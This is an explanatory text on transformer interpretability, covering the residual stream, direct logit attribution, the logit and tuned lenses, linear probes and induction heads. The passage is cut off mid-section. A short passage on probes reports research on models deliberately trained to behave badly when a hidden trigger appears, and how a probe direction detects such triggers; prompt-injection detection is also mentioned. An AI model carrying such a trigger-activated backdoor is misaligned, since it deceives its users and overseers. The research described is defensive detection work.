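# How attention heads and the residual stream determine what a transformer writes

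## What happens inside a transformer when it picks a token

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a stretch of text and scores every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. A sampling program uses those scores to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The same loop produces one-word answers, essays and computer programs.

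Engineers choose a network's layout and how it trains, but training sets its millions or billions of numbers (the weights), which come with no explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out much of the vocabulary that the field still uses for transformers. It covers toy models with at most two layers, but most of its method for breaking down a model's computation also applies to far larger ones.

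### From prompt to next token

Researchers still experiment on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small and anyone can download its weights. When it is given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokeniser splits the text into five tokens: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is", with each space belonging to the token after it. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries, which the model uses to look up a vector of 768 numbers in the embedding matrix. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. From then on, each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream.

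The five vectors now pass through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At each position, a head computes weights, which add up to 1, over that position and all earlier ones. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. The head's QK circuit sets the weights, and its OV circuit determines what gets copied. Only attention moves information between positions. The last position starts with a vector that represents only the token " is" in fifth place, so without attention it would never receive any information about France.

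The MLP works on one position at a time and applies the same weights at each. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer one (3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small), passes each of those numbers, called neurons, through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length of 768. Many newer models have multiple MLPs in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

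The architecture therefore allows more than one explanation of how the model completes the prompt. A head might carry information about "France" and "capital" to the last position, where an MLP combines them into an output that favours "Paris". Or an MLP at the position of " France" might look up Paris early, and a head might then carry the answer to the last position. Only experiments on the trained model can distinguish between these explanations.

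After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one number for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 5 for " Paris", 3 for " Lyon" and 2 for " the". The probabilities come to about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Adding 10 to all three logits would change none of them, so a logit means something only next to another logit. For this reason researchers usually report a logit difference. Here the difference between " Paris" and " Lyon" is 2, which makes " Paris" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely.

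The sampling program can take the top token every time or draw at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides all the logits before the softmax; at a temperature of 0.5 the chance of " Paris" in the example rises to 98 per cent. The draw is the only random step, since the same text always gives the same logits, apart from small rounding effects.

The program then adds " Paris" to the prompt as the sixth token and repeats the process until it reaches a length limit or draws a special end-of-text token. No position attends to later ones, so the vectors at the first five positions don't change, and the model can store the keys and values computed from them in a key-value cache. Later positions match against the keys and copy from the values. The cache grows with the text, and designers work hard to shrink it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report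 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the larger of its two new models needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs at a million tokens.

### The residual stream as a sum

Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the residual stream. They add to it. "Reading" from the stream means multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it means adding a vector, so the stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

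$$x_t^{\ell} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} a_t^{k,h} + m_t^{k}\Big)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding, $a_t^{k,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $k$ wrote at that position, and $m_t^k$ is what the MLP of layer $k$ wrote. In GPT-2 Small the final vector is a sum of 157 terms, leaving constant offsets aside: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

The sum matters because the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so applying it to the sum gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the results. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describes this as moving the unembedding inside the sum. Each of the 157 vectors then has its own positive or negative effect on the logit of " Paris", and these effects add up to the total. Without this property, an analyst would face one long nonlinear function with no obvious way to divide it into parts.

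The simplest transformer has no layers, so its logits are the embedding times the unembedding. It can only learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues point out that every larger transformer also contains this direct path, where it often seems to capture pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. The MLP in layer 7, for example, applies a nonlinear function to everything that earlier components wrote. The list of 157 vectors therefore records what each component contributed to this one prediction, but not why it did so or what later components would have written if an earlier one had been absent. What a component writes stays in the stream unless something later cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that do this by writing the negative of what they read.

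Normalisation makes the picture messier. Components read a rescaled copy of the stream, and so does the unembedding. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and offset to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

RMSNorm, a common alternative to LayerNorm, skips the subtraction of the mean. Analysts can fold $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring matrices because they all act linearly. They cannot fold in the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on every component that has written to the residual stream.

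Because of normalisation, a component can change a coordinate it doesn't write to, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose one component writes 3 along the first axis, another writes 4 along the second, and normalisation divides their sum by its length, which is 5. The first coordinate is then 3/5, or 0.6. Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the first coordinate would be 1, so the second component reduces the first coordinate by 40 per cent.

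The usual workaround is to freeze the divisor at the value it had in the run under study, which restores the plain sum. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared the frozen estimate of the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream. The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect. With an error that large, the biggest contributors are probably still recognisable, but a ranking of heads with similar effects is unreliable. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing the divisors with constants, one at a time, and in the resulting model the estimate was exact. The same treatment raised the prediction loss of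 GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, by only about 0.03, so these models can predict almost as well without a varying divisor.

Some recent models depart from the plain sum altogether. DeepSeek-V4 carries a stack of four residual streams, $X_\ell$, and updates it by

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\,\mathcal{F}_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

Here $A_\ell$ combines the four streams into one input for the layer $\mathcal{F}_\ell$, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's output across the four streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another as they bypass the layer. All three depend partly on the text. The final state is still a sum when expanded across layers, but each layer's output is multiplied by the mixing matrix $B$ of every later layer.

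In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters in practice on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models. Switching off the mixing in the second half of the network raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 1.9 per cent, while switching it off in the first half raised it by 41 per cent. But holding each early mixing matrix at its average value, whatever the text, raised perplexity by only 0.2 per cent, so an analyst who treats those matrices as constants would probably lose little on ordinary web text.

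Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs. The weights vary from token to token, so a late layer can give less weight to what an early one wrote. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model using a version that needs fewer computing resources, which sums the outputs within blocks of layers and weights the blocks. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. Most results in later chapters come from models with the plain sum.

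### Features and superposition

To interpret the vector of 768 numbers that a head writes, researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for a recognisable property or concept, such as "this is a country" or "this text is in French". The further the vector extends along a direction, the stronger that feature is. The individual numbers are poor candidates for units of meaning, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's output unchanged.

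The residual stream has limited space for the information that passes through it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first half of a 50-layer model contains 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons have to communicate through the stream. According to the superposition hypothesis, models deal with this limit by storing more features than they have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

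Two dimensions can hold three features, though imperfectly. For example, "France", "computer code" and "past tense" can be represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only "France" is active, with strength 2, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct values. But if "France" and "computer code" are both active with strength 2, the reading for each is 1, half its true value. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel. This kind of packing is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

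A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a small network that researchers train on activations from a large body of text, with an encoder that turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder $D$ that turns the list back into an approximation of $h$. The standard training objective is to minimise

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

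The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, scaled by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero. In the plane, a successful autoencoder would rewrite the vector for "France" as a single active feature out of three. For GPT-2 Small, a dictionary eight times as wide as the stream would have 6,144 entries. Researchers would name each entry by looking at the passages where it is most active.

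Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the entries in these dictionaries may never or almost never activate if the autoencoder is poorly tuned, and that two training runs differing only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. A feature can also fail to activate on an input that fits it. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Superposition itself remains a hypothesis for large language models, since autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. It seems safest to treat a dictionary as one workable description of the activations, not necessarily the only one.

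### Reading a property and changing it

Suppose someone trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the vector at the last position of prompts like the one about France, and it learns to tell with near-perfect accuracy whether the country is in Europe. The vector evidently contains that information, but the model may not use it to arrive at " Paris", because the later layers and the unembedding might be unaffected by the direction that the probe found. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes the same criticism of pictures of attention, which can highlight a token without identifying what information moved or whether the prediction depended on it.

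A probe gives correlational evidence, but causal evidence requires an intervention: changing the vector along the direction in question, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the logits change. Barez and colleagues require more than a change in the logits to conclude that a feature represents a concept. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it should be enough to produce the matching behaviour, and the effect should be specific to that concept.

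The two kinds of evidence can differ widely even when the measurements are careful. Zhao and colleagues also measured how DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its four streams, and found that a typical component effectively reads from 2.0 of them and writes to 1.8. Those figures suggest that two streams per component would be enough. To test this, they kept only the two largest weights for each token, scaled up to preserve the total, first for reading and then for writing. Perplexity rose by 12 to 14 per cent, and the average score on six benchmarks fell by 2.9 to 6.6 percentage points. When they kept the three largest weights, perplexity rose by at most 2.7 per cent and the average score fell by at most 0.4 points, so the model's predictions depend on the third-largest weight even though it is small.

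## Tracing a token's score back to the parts that produced it

Because the final residual stream is a sum, an analyst can split the gap between two candidate tokens' scores into one number for each head and MLP. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It needs only one run of the model and some multiplication, so they often try it first when they want to know which components raised one token's score relative to another's.

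### Direct logit attribution

Write the final vector at the last position as $x = \sum_i c_i$, where each $c_i$ is the embedding or the output of one head or MLP. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the unembedding vectors of tokens $a$ and $b$. In a model with LayerNorm, the logit difference is

$$z_a - z_b = \left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta\right)\cdot(u_a-u_b)$$

With $\sigma$ frozen at its value from the run, the expression splits into

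$$z_a - z_b = \sum_i \left(\frac{c_i-\mu_i}{\sigma}\odot\gamma\right)\cdot(u_a-u_b) \;+\; \beta\cdot(u_a-u_b)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of the entries of $c_i$. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one component, and the last term is a fixed offset that belongs to none of them. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out, freezing the divisor leaves the computed result unchanged, so the contributions still add up to the true logit difference.

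Suppose that after "The capital of France is" only four components directly affect the logit difference between " Paris" and " London". An MLP in layer 9 adds 2.0 to the difference, a head in layer 7 adds 0.9 and a head in layer 2 adds 0.1. A head in layer 11 subtracts 0.5, which favours " London". The total is 2.5. Since $e^{2.5}$ is about 12.2, the model gives " Paris" about 12 times the probability of " London".

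The result depends on which token the analyst picks for comparison. A head that adds 3 to the logit of every capital city contributes nothing to the difference between " Paris" and " London", though it may be why both score higher than " the".

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used the method to trace errors on a letter-prediction task. The researchers had already found a circuit with three components. On inputs built to cause mistakes with the letter A, all three made negative contributions, and head 10 of layer 10 made by far the largest. Further attribution showed that this head consistently favoured the letter Q.

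Contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. In the example, the MLP's +2.0 multiplies the odds of " Paris" against " London" by about 7.4, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on all the other logits. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the change in probability among the layers by accumulating gradients along a path that includes the softmax, so the layers' shares add up exactly to the total change.

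A contribution is also not quite a forecast of what would happen if the component were missing, because $\sigma$ would then change too. Baroni and colleagues write the two quantities as

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)W_U, \qquad \mathrm{DLA}(c) = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)\,W_U$$

where $r$ is the final stream, $c$ is the component's output and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The direct effect (DE) uses a new divisor after subtracting $c$, while direct logit attribution (DLA) keeps the old one. In the earlier example of two components that write 3 and 4 along separate axes, the frozen estimate of the second one's effect on the first coordinate is zero, although removing it raises that coordinate from 0.6 to 1. The 49 per cent error that Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small is the average gap between these two quantities. They also fine-tuned a copy of the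 model without touching its normalisation, and its error was 58 per cent. The extra training therefore can't explain why the error fell to zero in the version with constant divisors.

### Effects that pass through later components

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component writes directly into the final sum. In the Paris example, the head in layer 2 contributes just +0.1, so the attribution table ranks it last of the four, but it could still be the most important head in the model. Suppose it carries the information about France to the last position, and the MLP in layer 9 needs this information to produce its +2.0. Removing the head would then remove both contributions and cut the logit difference from 2.5 to 0.4, making " Paris" only 1.5 times as likely as " London".

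The opposite error also occurs, when a component has a large contribution that later components cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. They tracked the output $b$ of one head in layer 0 by measuring how much of it remained in the later stream $a$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

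The ratio is 1 when the stream contains all of $b$ and 0 when it contains none. On 300 samples of training text, it stayed close to 1 until layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output and together removed about 91 per cent of it. When Janiak and colleagues kept that output out of the values that these six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so what the six heads wrote depended on what the first head had written.

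Next they looked for prompts where attribution would overstate this head's role. In one, the model correctly completed "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with " bottom". Direct logit attribution suggested that the head helped " bottom" beat " top". But when they replaced the head's input with activations from 300 unrelated passages, its measured contribution barely changed. If the head had been using the words about the cupboard, its contribution should have changed without them, as the contributions of four other highly ranked heads did.

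The attribution was arithmetically correct, since the head did write a vector that favours " bottom", but that entry is misleading without the layer 2 entries that cancel it. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so their result doesn't show how common the problem is. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching, which tests a component's effect by replacing its activation.

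### The logit lens

Instead of splitting the final sum into parts, an analyst can stop the sum early and see which token is ahead. In the Paris example, the difference between " Paris" and " London" is 0.1 after layer 2, 1.0 after layer 7, 3.0 after layer 9 and 2.5 at the end. The logit lens does this for the whole vocabulary. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to it, the model's real logits and the lens's logits are

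$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)W_U, \qquad \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The lens sets the remaining updates to zero. It also divides by the standard deviation of $h_\ell$ instead of the final stream's, which rescales the running totals.

The result may not make sense, because a model could store its intermediate results in a format that the unembedding can't decode and convert them at the end. But layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so a direction often keeps its meaning from one layer to the next. When the technique appeared in 2020, it worked well on GPT-2, with the distributions moving fairly steadily towards the final answer, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Early guesses were often wrong but sensible, such as a word of the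 right part of speech. But on a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the second " plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the earlier word, but the lens didn't show it.

The lens worked less well on other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in a version that also applied the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's average output using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the gap between the average outputs of the Pythia models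 with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why early layers are hard to read in this way. First, later layers may add something that is far from zero on average. The model can rely on this as a constant, but an early vector lacks it. Second, the stream's format drifts with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, two dimensions with extremely high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream's statistics. Even with these two excluded, the further apart two layers were, the less alike their patterns of variation.

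### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both problems by learning a translation for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's format to the final one. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final output. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the actual next word, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

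The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, and with much less bias. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a small loss of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions in the model's activations that most affected the lens's output. Removing these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output as well. They also used the way the predictions changed from layer to layer to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input by an attacker), often with near-perfect accuracy.

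But matching the final output is a questionable goal for someone who wants to see the steps that led to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt had the answer "red", which the model could reach by first identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model's layers onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58 per cent, then "Mars" and later "red". "Mars" also appeared in some of the tuned lens's readings, but it ranked below predictions of the output.

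Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate concept the model had to compute. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens. It found almost none on two sets, where the next token was uninformative (a full stop in one and a line break in the other). Their own method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, did best on all six. They had a stake in their own method doing best, but less of a stake in which of the two older lenses came second.

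They also found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the two lenses came almost entirely from $b_\ell$. Without it, the two lenses gave nearly identical readings. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, the improvement it gives the tuned lens in these layers can't reflect anything about the particular text. A lens can lower its average error by predicting common tokens. Belrose and colleagues worked with different models, so their early-layer results may have another source, but good next-token prediction is not enough to show that a lens has revealed the computation. The tuned lens is still the better choice for finding out how early the final answer becomes predictable.

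### Linear probes

Lenses express a vector as a list of tokens. To look for a property that has no obvious token, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, researchers train a probe on labelled examples:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a single direction. For classification, $g$ turns the result into probabilities. If the probe works on new examples, the activation contains enough information to predict the label.

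A probe may succeed even if the model's activations don't contain the property itself. A probe for parts of speech might be detecting how common a word is, since the two are correlated, and a powerful probe can also learn arbitrary patterns. Barez and colleagues describe a check that Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 95 per cent on real labels and 90 per cent on random ones, the difference of 5 points (its selectivity) suggests that most of its success is weak evidence about the model.

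Even a genuine property may go unused, for example because it is left over from an earlier step and no later layer reads it. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed what the probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. For a single probe direction $w$ the operation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

This leaves $\tilde{h}$ with no component along $w$. If the model then does worse on a task, the removed information probably mattered, although the removal may also have damaged other information that shared the direction. If nothing changes, the model may still use the property, because there may be another copy of it elsewhere in the activations.

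Being able to read a property from a model's activations is enough for some purposes. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, studied models trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They took pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. None of the pairs contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. Such a direction is useful for a warning system even if the model never uses it to decide how to behave.

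### A whole forward pass as one linear map

Freezing the final divisor makes one step linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended the idea to the entire model. He recorded the divisors in every normalisation layer, the attention weights and the nonlinear factors in the MLPs, and held them all constant. What remains is a chain of matrix multiplications, which collapses into one matrix for each input token:

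$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^{+}(x^*)\,x_i^*$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$, $y^*$ is the final vector before the unembedding, and $J_i^{+}$ is a matrix that depends on the whole input. The reconstruction error was about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit precision. Golden applied the method to models from six open-weight families. The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

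The Swish function, which some MLPs use, illustrates the effect of freezing. It multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x=2$ the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding the factor at 0.88 gives the linear function $0.88x$, which matches Swish at 2. But at $x=1$ it gives 0.88 instead of 0.73, and at $x=-2$ it gives −1.76 instead of −0.24. Similarly, the full model's matrices reproduce its output for the text used to compute them, but Golden has to compute new ones for every other text.

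The word "locally" in the title is therefore easy to misread. In calculus, a local linear approximation describes how a function responds to small changes near a point. Golden's matrices reproduce the transformer's output when multiplied by the input, but they don't describe how the output would respond to a small change in the input, because that change would also alter the quantities he froze. The ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of a function's partial derivatives, does describe that response, although multiplying it by the input doesn't reproduce the output.

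For any non-zero vector $x$ and any vector $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ turns $x$ into $y$, so reproducing one output with a matrix shows little by itself. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's weights. He broke each one down into directions ranked by strength and found that a few of them accounted for most of its effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continued with "most", the strongest output directions corresponded to tokens such as "most" and "one". The input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

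The matrices show how each input token contributed to the output, given the attention weights and MLP factors for that prompt. They don't explain why the weights and factors took those values, even though the model responds to context mostly by changing them. For the France prompt, such a map could show that the embedding of " France" contributed heavily to " Paris", but the attention weights that carried the information to the last position would be fixed numbers in the map.

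## What attention heads look for and what they move

Golden's maps take the attention weights as given. To explain those weights, researchers study a head's QK circuit separately from its OV circuit, which does the copying. They can analyze either circuit without knowing the other because the two use different matrices.

### The score and the write

Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ the stream at an earlier one, both after normalisation. The head multiplies $x_t$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score is their dot product, scaled by the square root of their length $d$ (64 in GPT-2 Small):

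$$s_{tj} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. A softmax then turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{tj}$, and the head adds a weighted sum to the stream at position $t$:

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i\le t} e^{s_{ti}}}, \qquad a_t = \sum_{j\le t} \alpha_{tj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

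Here $W_V$ compresses $x_j$ to a short value vector and $W_O$ expands the result to the full width of the stream.

The attention weight on a token depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. For "The capital of France is", suppose a head at the last position gives " France" a score of 3, " capital" a score of 1 and the other three tokens 0. The weights are then about 78 per cent on " France", 11 per cent on " capital" and 4 per cent on each of the others. If the score of " of" rose to 3, the weight on " France" would drop to 45 per cent, although its own score had not changed.

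The split between the two circuits limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer models without MLPs, where each head acts on patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. The QK circuit relates the first two and the OV circuit relates the first and third, but nothing in the head relates all three. If a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors like this in the weights.

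Position complicates the formula. In GPT-2, $x_t$ and $x_j$ already contain the position vector. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in the query and key by angles that grow with their positions. The score becomes

$$s_{tj} = \frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-t} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $R_{j-t}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Take a query and a key of length 2 that point the same way in a plane. Their dot product is 4 with no rotation, 2 after a rotation of 60 degrees and 0 after 90. A head with rotary encoding thus has a different $W_{QK}$ for every distance, and the same two residual vectors can score high when close together and low when far apart.

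### Large weights with small or negative effects

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token matches the query. In that case, the head often puts most of the weight on a default token with a small value vector, such as the first token in the text, which is called an attention sink. If a head puts 90 per cent of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10 per cent on a token whose value vector has length 5, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the other token one of length 0.5. Looking only at the attention weights would therefore give the wrong idea of which token contributes more. Elhage and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector, although even a long vector has no effect if nothing later in the model reads its direction.

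In any given head, a few tokens receive most of the attention weight. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-style network to reconstruct partly masked attention patterns, and it failed until they put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale.

A sink can still take part in a computation, for example by helping a head count how often a word appears. If a sink and the word "games" have equal scores and all other tokens have very low ones, the total share of attention on "games" is 1/2 when the word appears once, 2/3 when it appears twice and 3/4 when it appears three times. Without the sink, the share would be close to 1 however often the word appeared. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar et al., 2025) reports a feature in the first layer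 of GPT-2 Small that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times, but does not trace it to a sink.

Friedman and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every head in that model and tried to describe the resulting features with explicit rules instead of the usual lists of example passages. For instance, one first-layer feature activates on "then" if "If" came earlier. Around 100 pairs like "If" and "then" per feature were enough to describe most features well, though the results were worse in later layers.

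Friedman and colleagues also found absence rules, under which a feature is active only if certain words are missing. One feature is active when "com" follows "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it attracts attention away from "://" and its value vector lowers the feature's activation. Anyone who looked only at passages where the feature is active would miss this. When the researchers put one to four copies of such a distracting word in front of suitable passages, the features weakened further with each copy. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how common absence rules are, from over a quarter of features to a majority.

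A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token it attends to, whereas most heads in the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed raise it. When earlier components favour a word that already appears in the text, the head's query matches the earlier occurrence and its OV circuit lowers that word's logit. If earlier heads have raised the logit of " London" by 3 because the text mentions London, the suppression head might subtract 1. Direct logit attribution would correctly show that the head lowers the " London" logit, but not that it does so only when something else has already promoted the word. The subtraction can improve predictions, since a word's earlier appearance is often a poor reason to repeat it.

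### The induction circuit

In a one-layer model, a head can only compare tokens and their positions, but in a two-layer model, a second-layer head can also use what earlier heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three forms of composition. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output changes a later head's query, and in K-composition, it changes the later head's keys. Both affect where the later head attends. In V-composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of what the later head copies, so the pair behaves like a single "virtual" head that moves information in two steps.

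The best-known example of K-composition is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose token A stands at position 5, token B at position 6, and A again at position 20. The circuit predicts B next, as follows:

1. At position 6, a head in an early layer attends to the previous position and writes "the token before this one was A" into the stream.
2. At position 20, a head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, A.
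3. The later head's key at position 6 contains the note from the first step, which matches the query. Position 6 gets a high score.
4. The later head's OV circuit copies B from position 6 to position 20, where it raises the logit of B.

If the keys represented only the tokens at their own positions, the query would match position 5, and the head would copy A. The first step shifts the match one place forward. In the formula, the stream at position 6 is the embedding $e_B$ plus the earlier head's output $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_A$ plus other terms, so the score between positions 20 and 6 includes

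$$e_A^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A$$

This term has to be large when the same token appears at both ends, and small otherwise.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021 in two-layer models without MLPs. To rule out ordinary word associations, they tested the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. A software bug affected their diagram of how strongly heads compose, so the random-token test is the sounder evidence. Some induction heads match on more than one preceding token, and they can also form by another method in models that store positions in the residual stream.

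### How much in-context learning depends on induction

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model can write " trees" after the prompt " cat → cats, dog → dogs, tree →". An induction head can't produce this answer by copying, because " trees" does not appear in the prompt.

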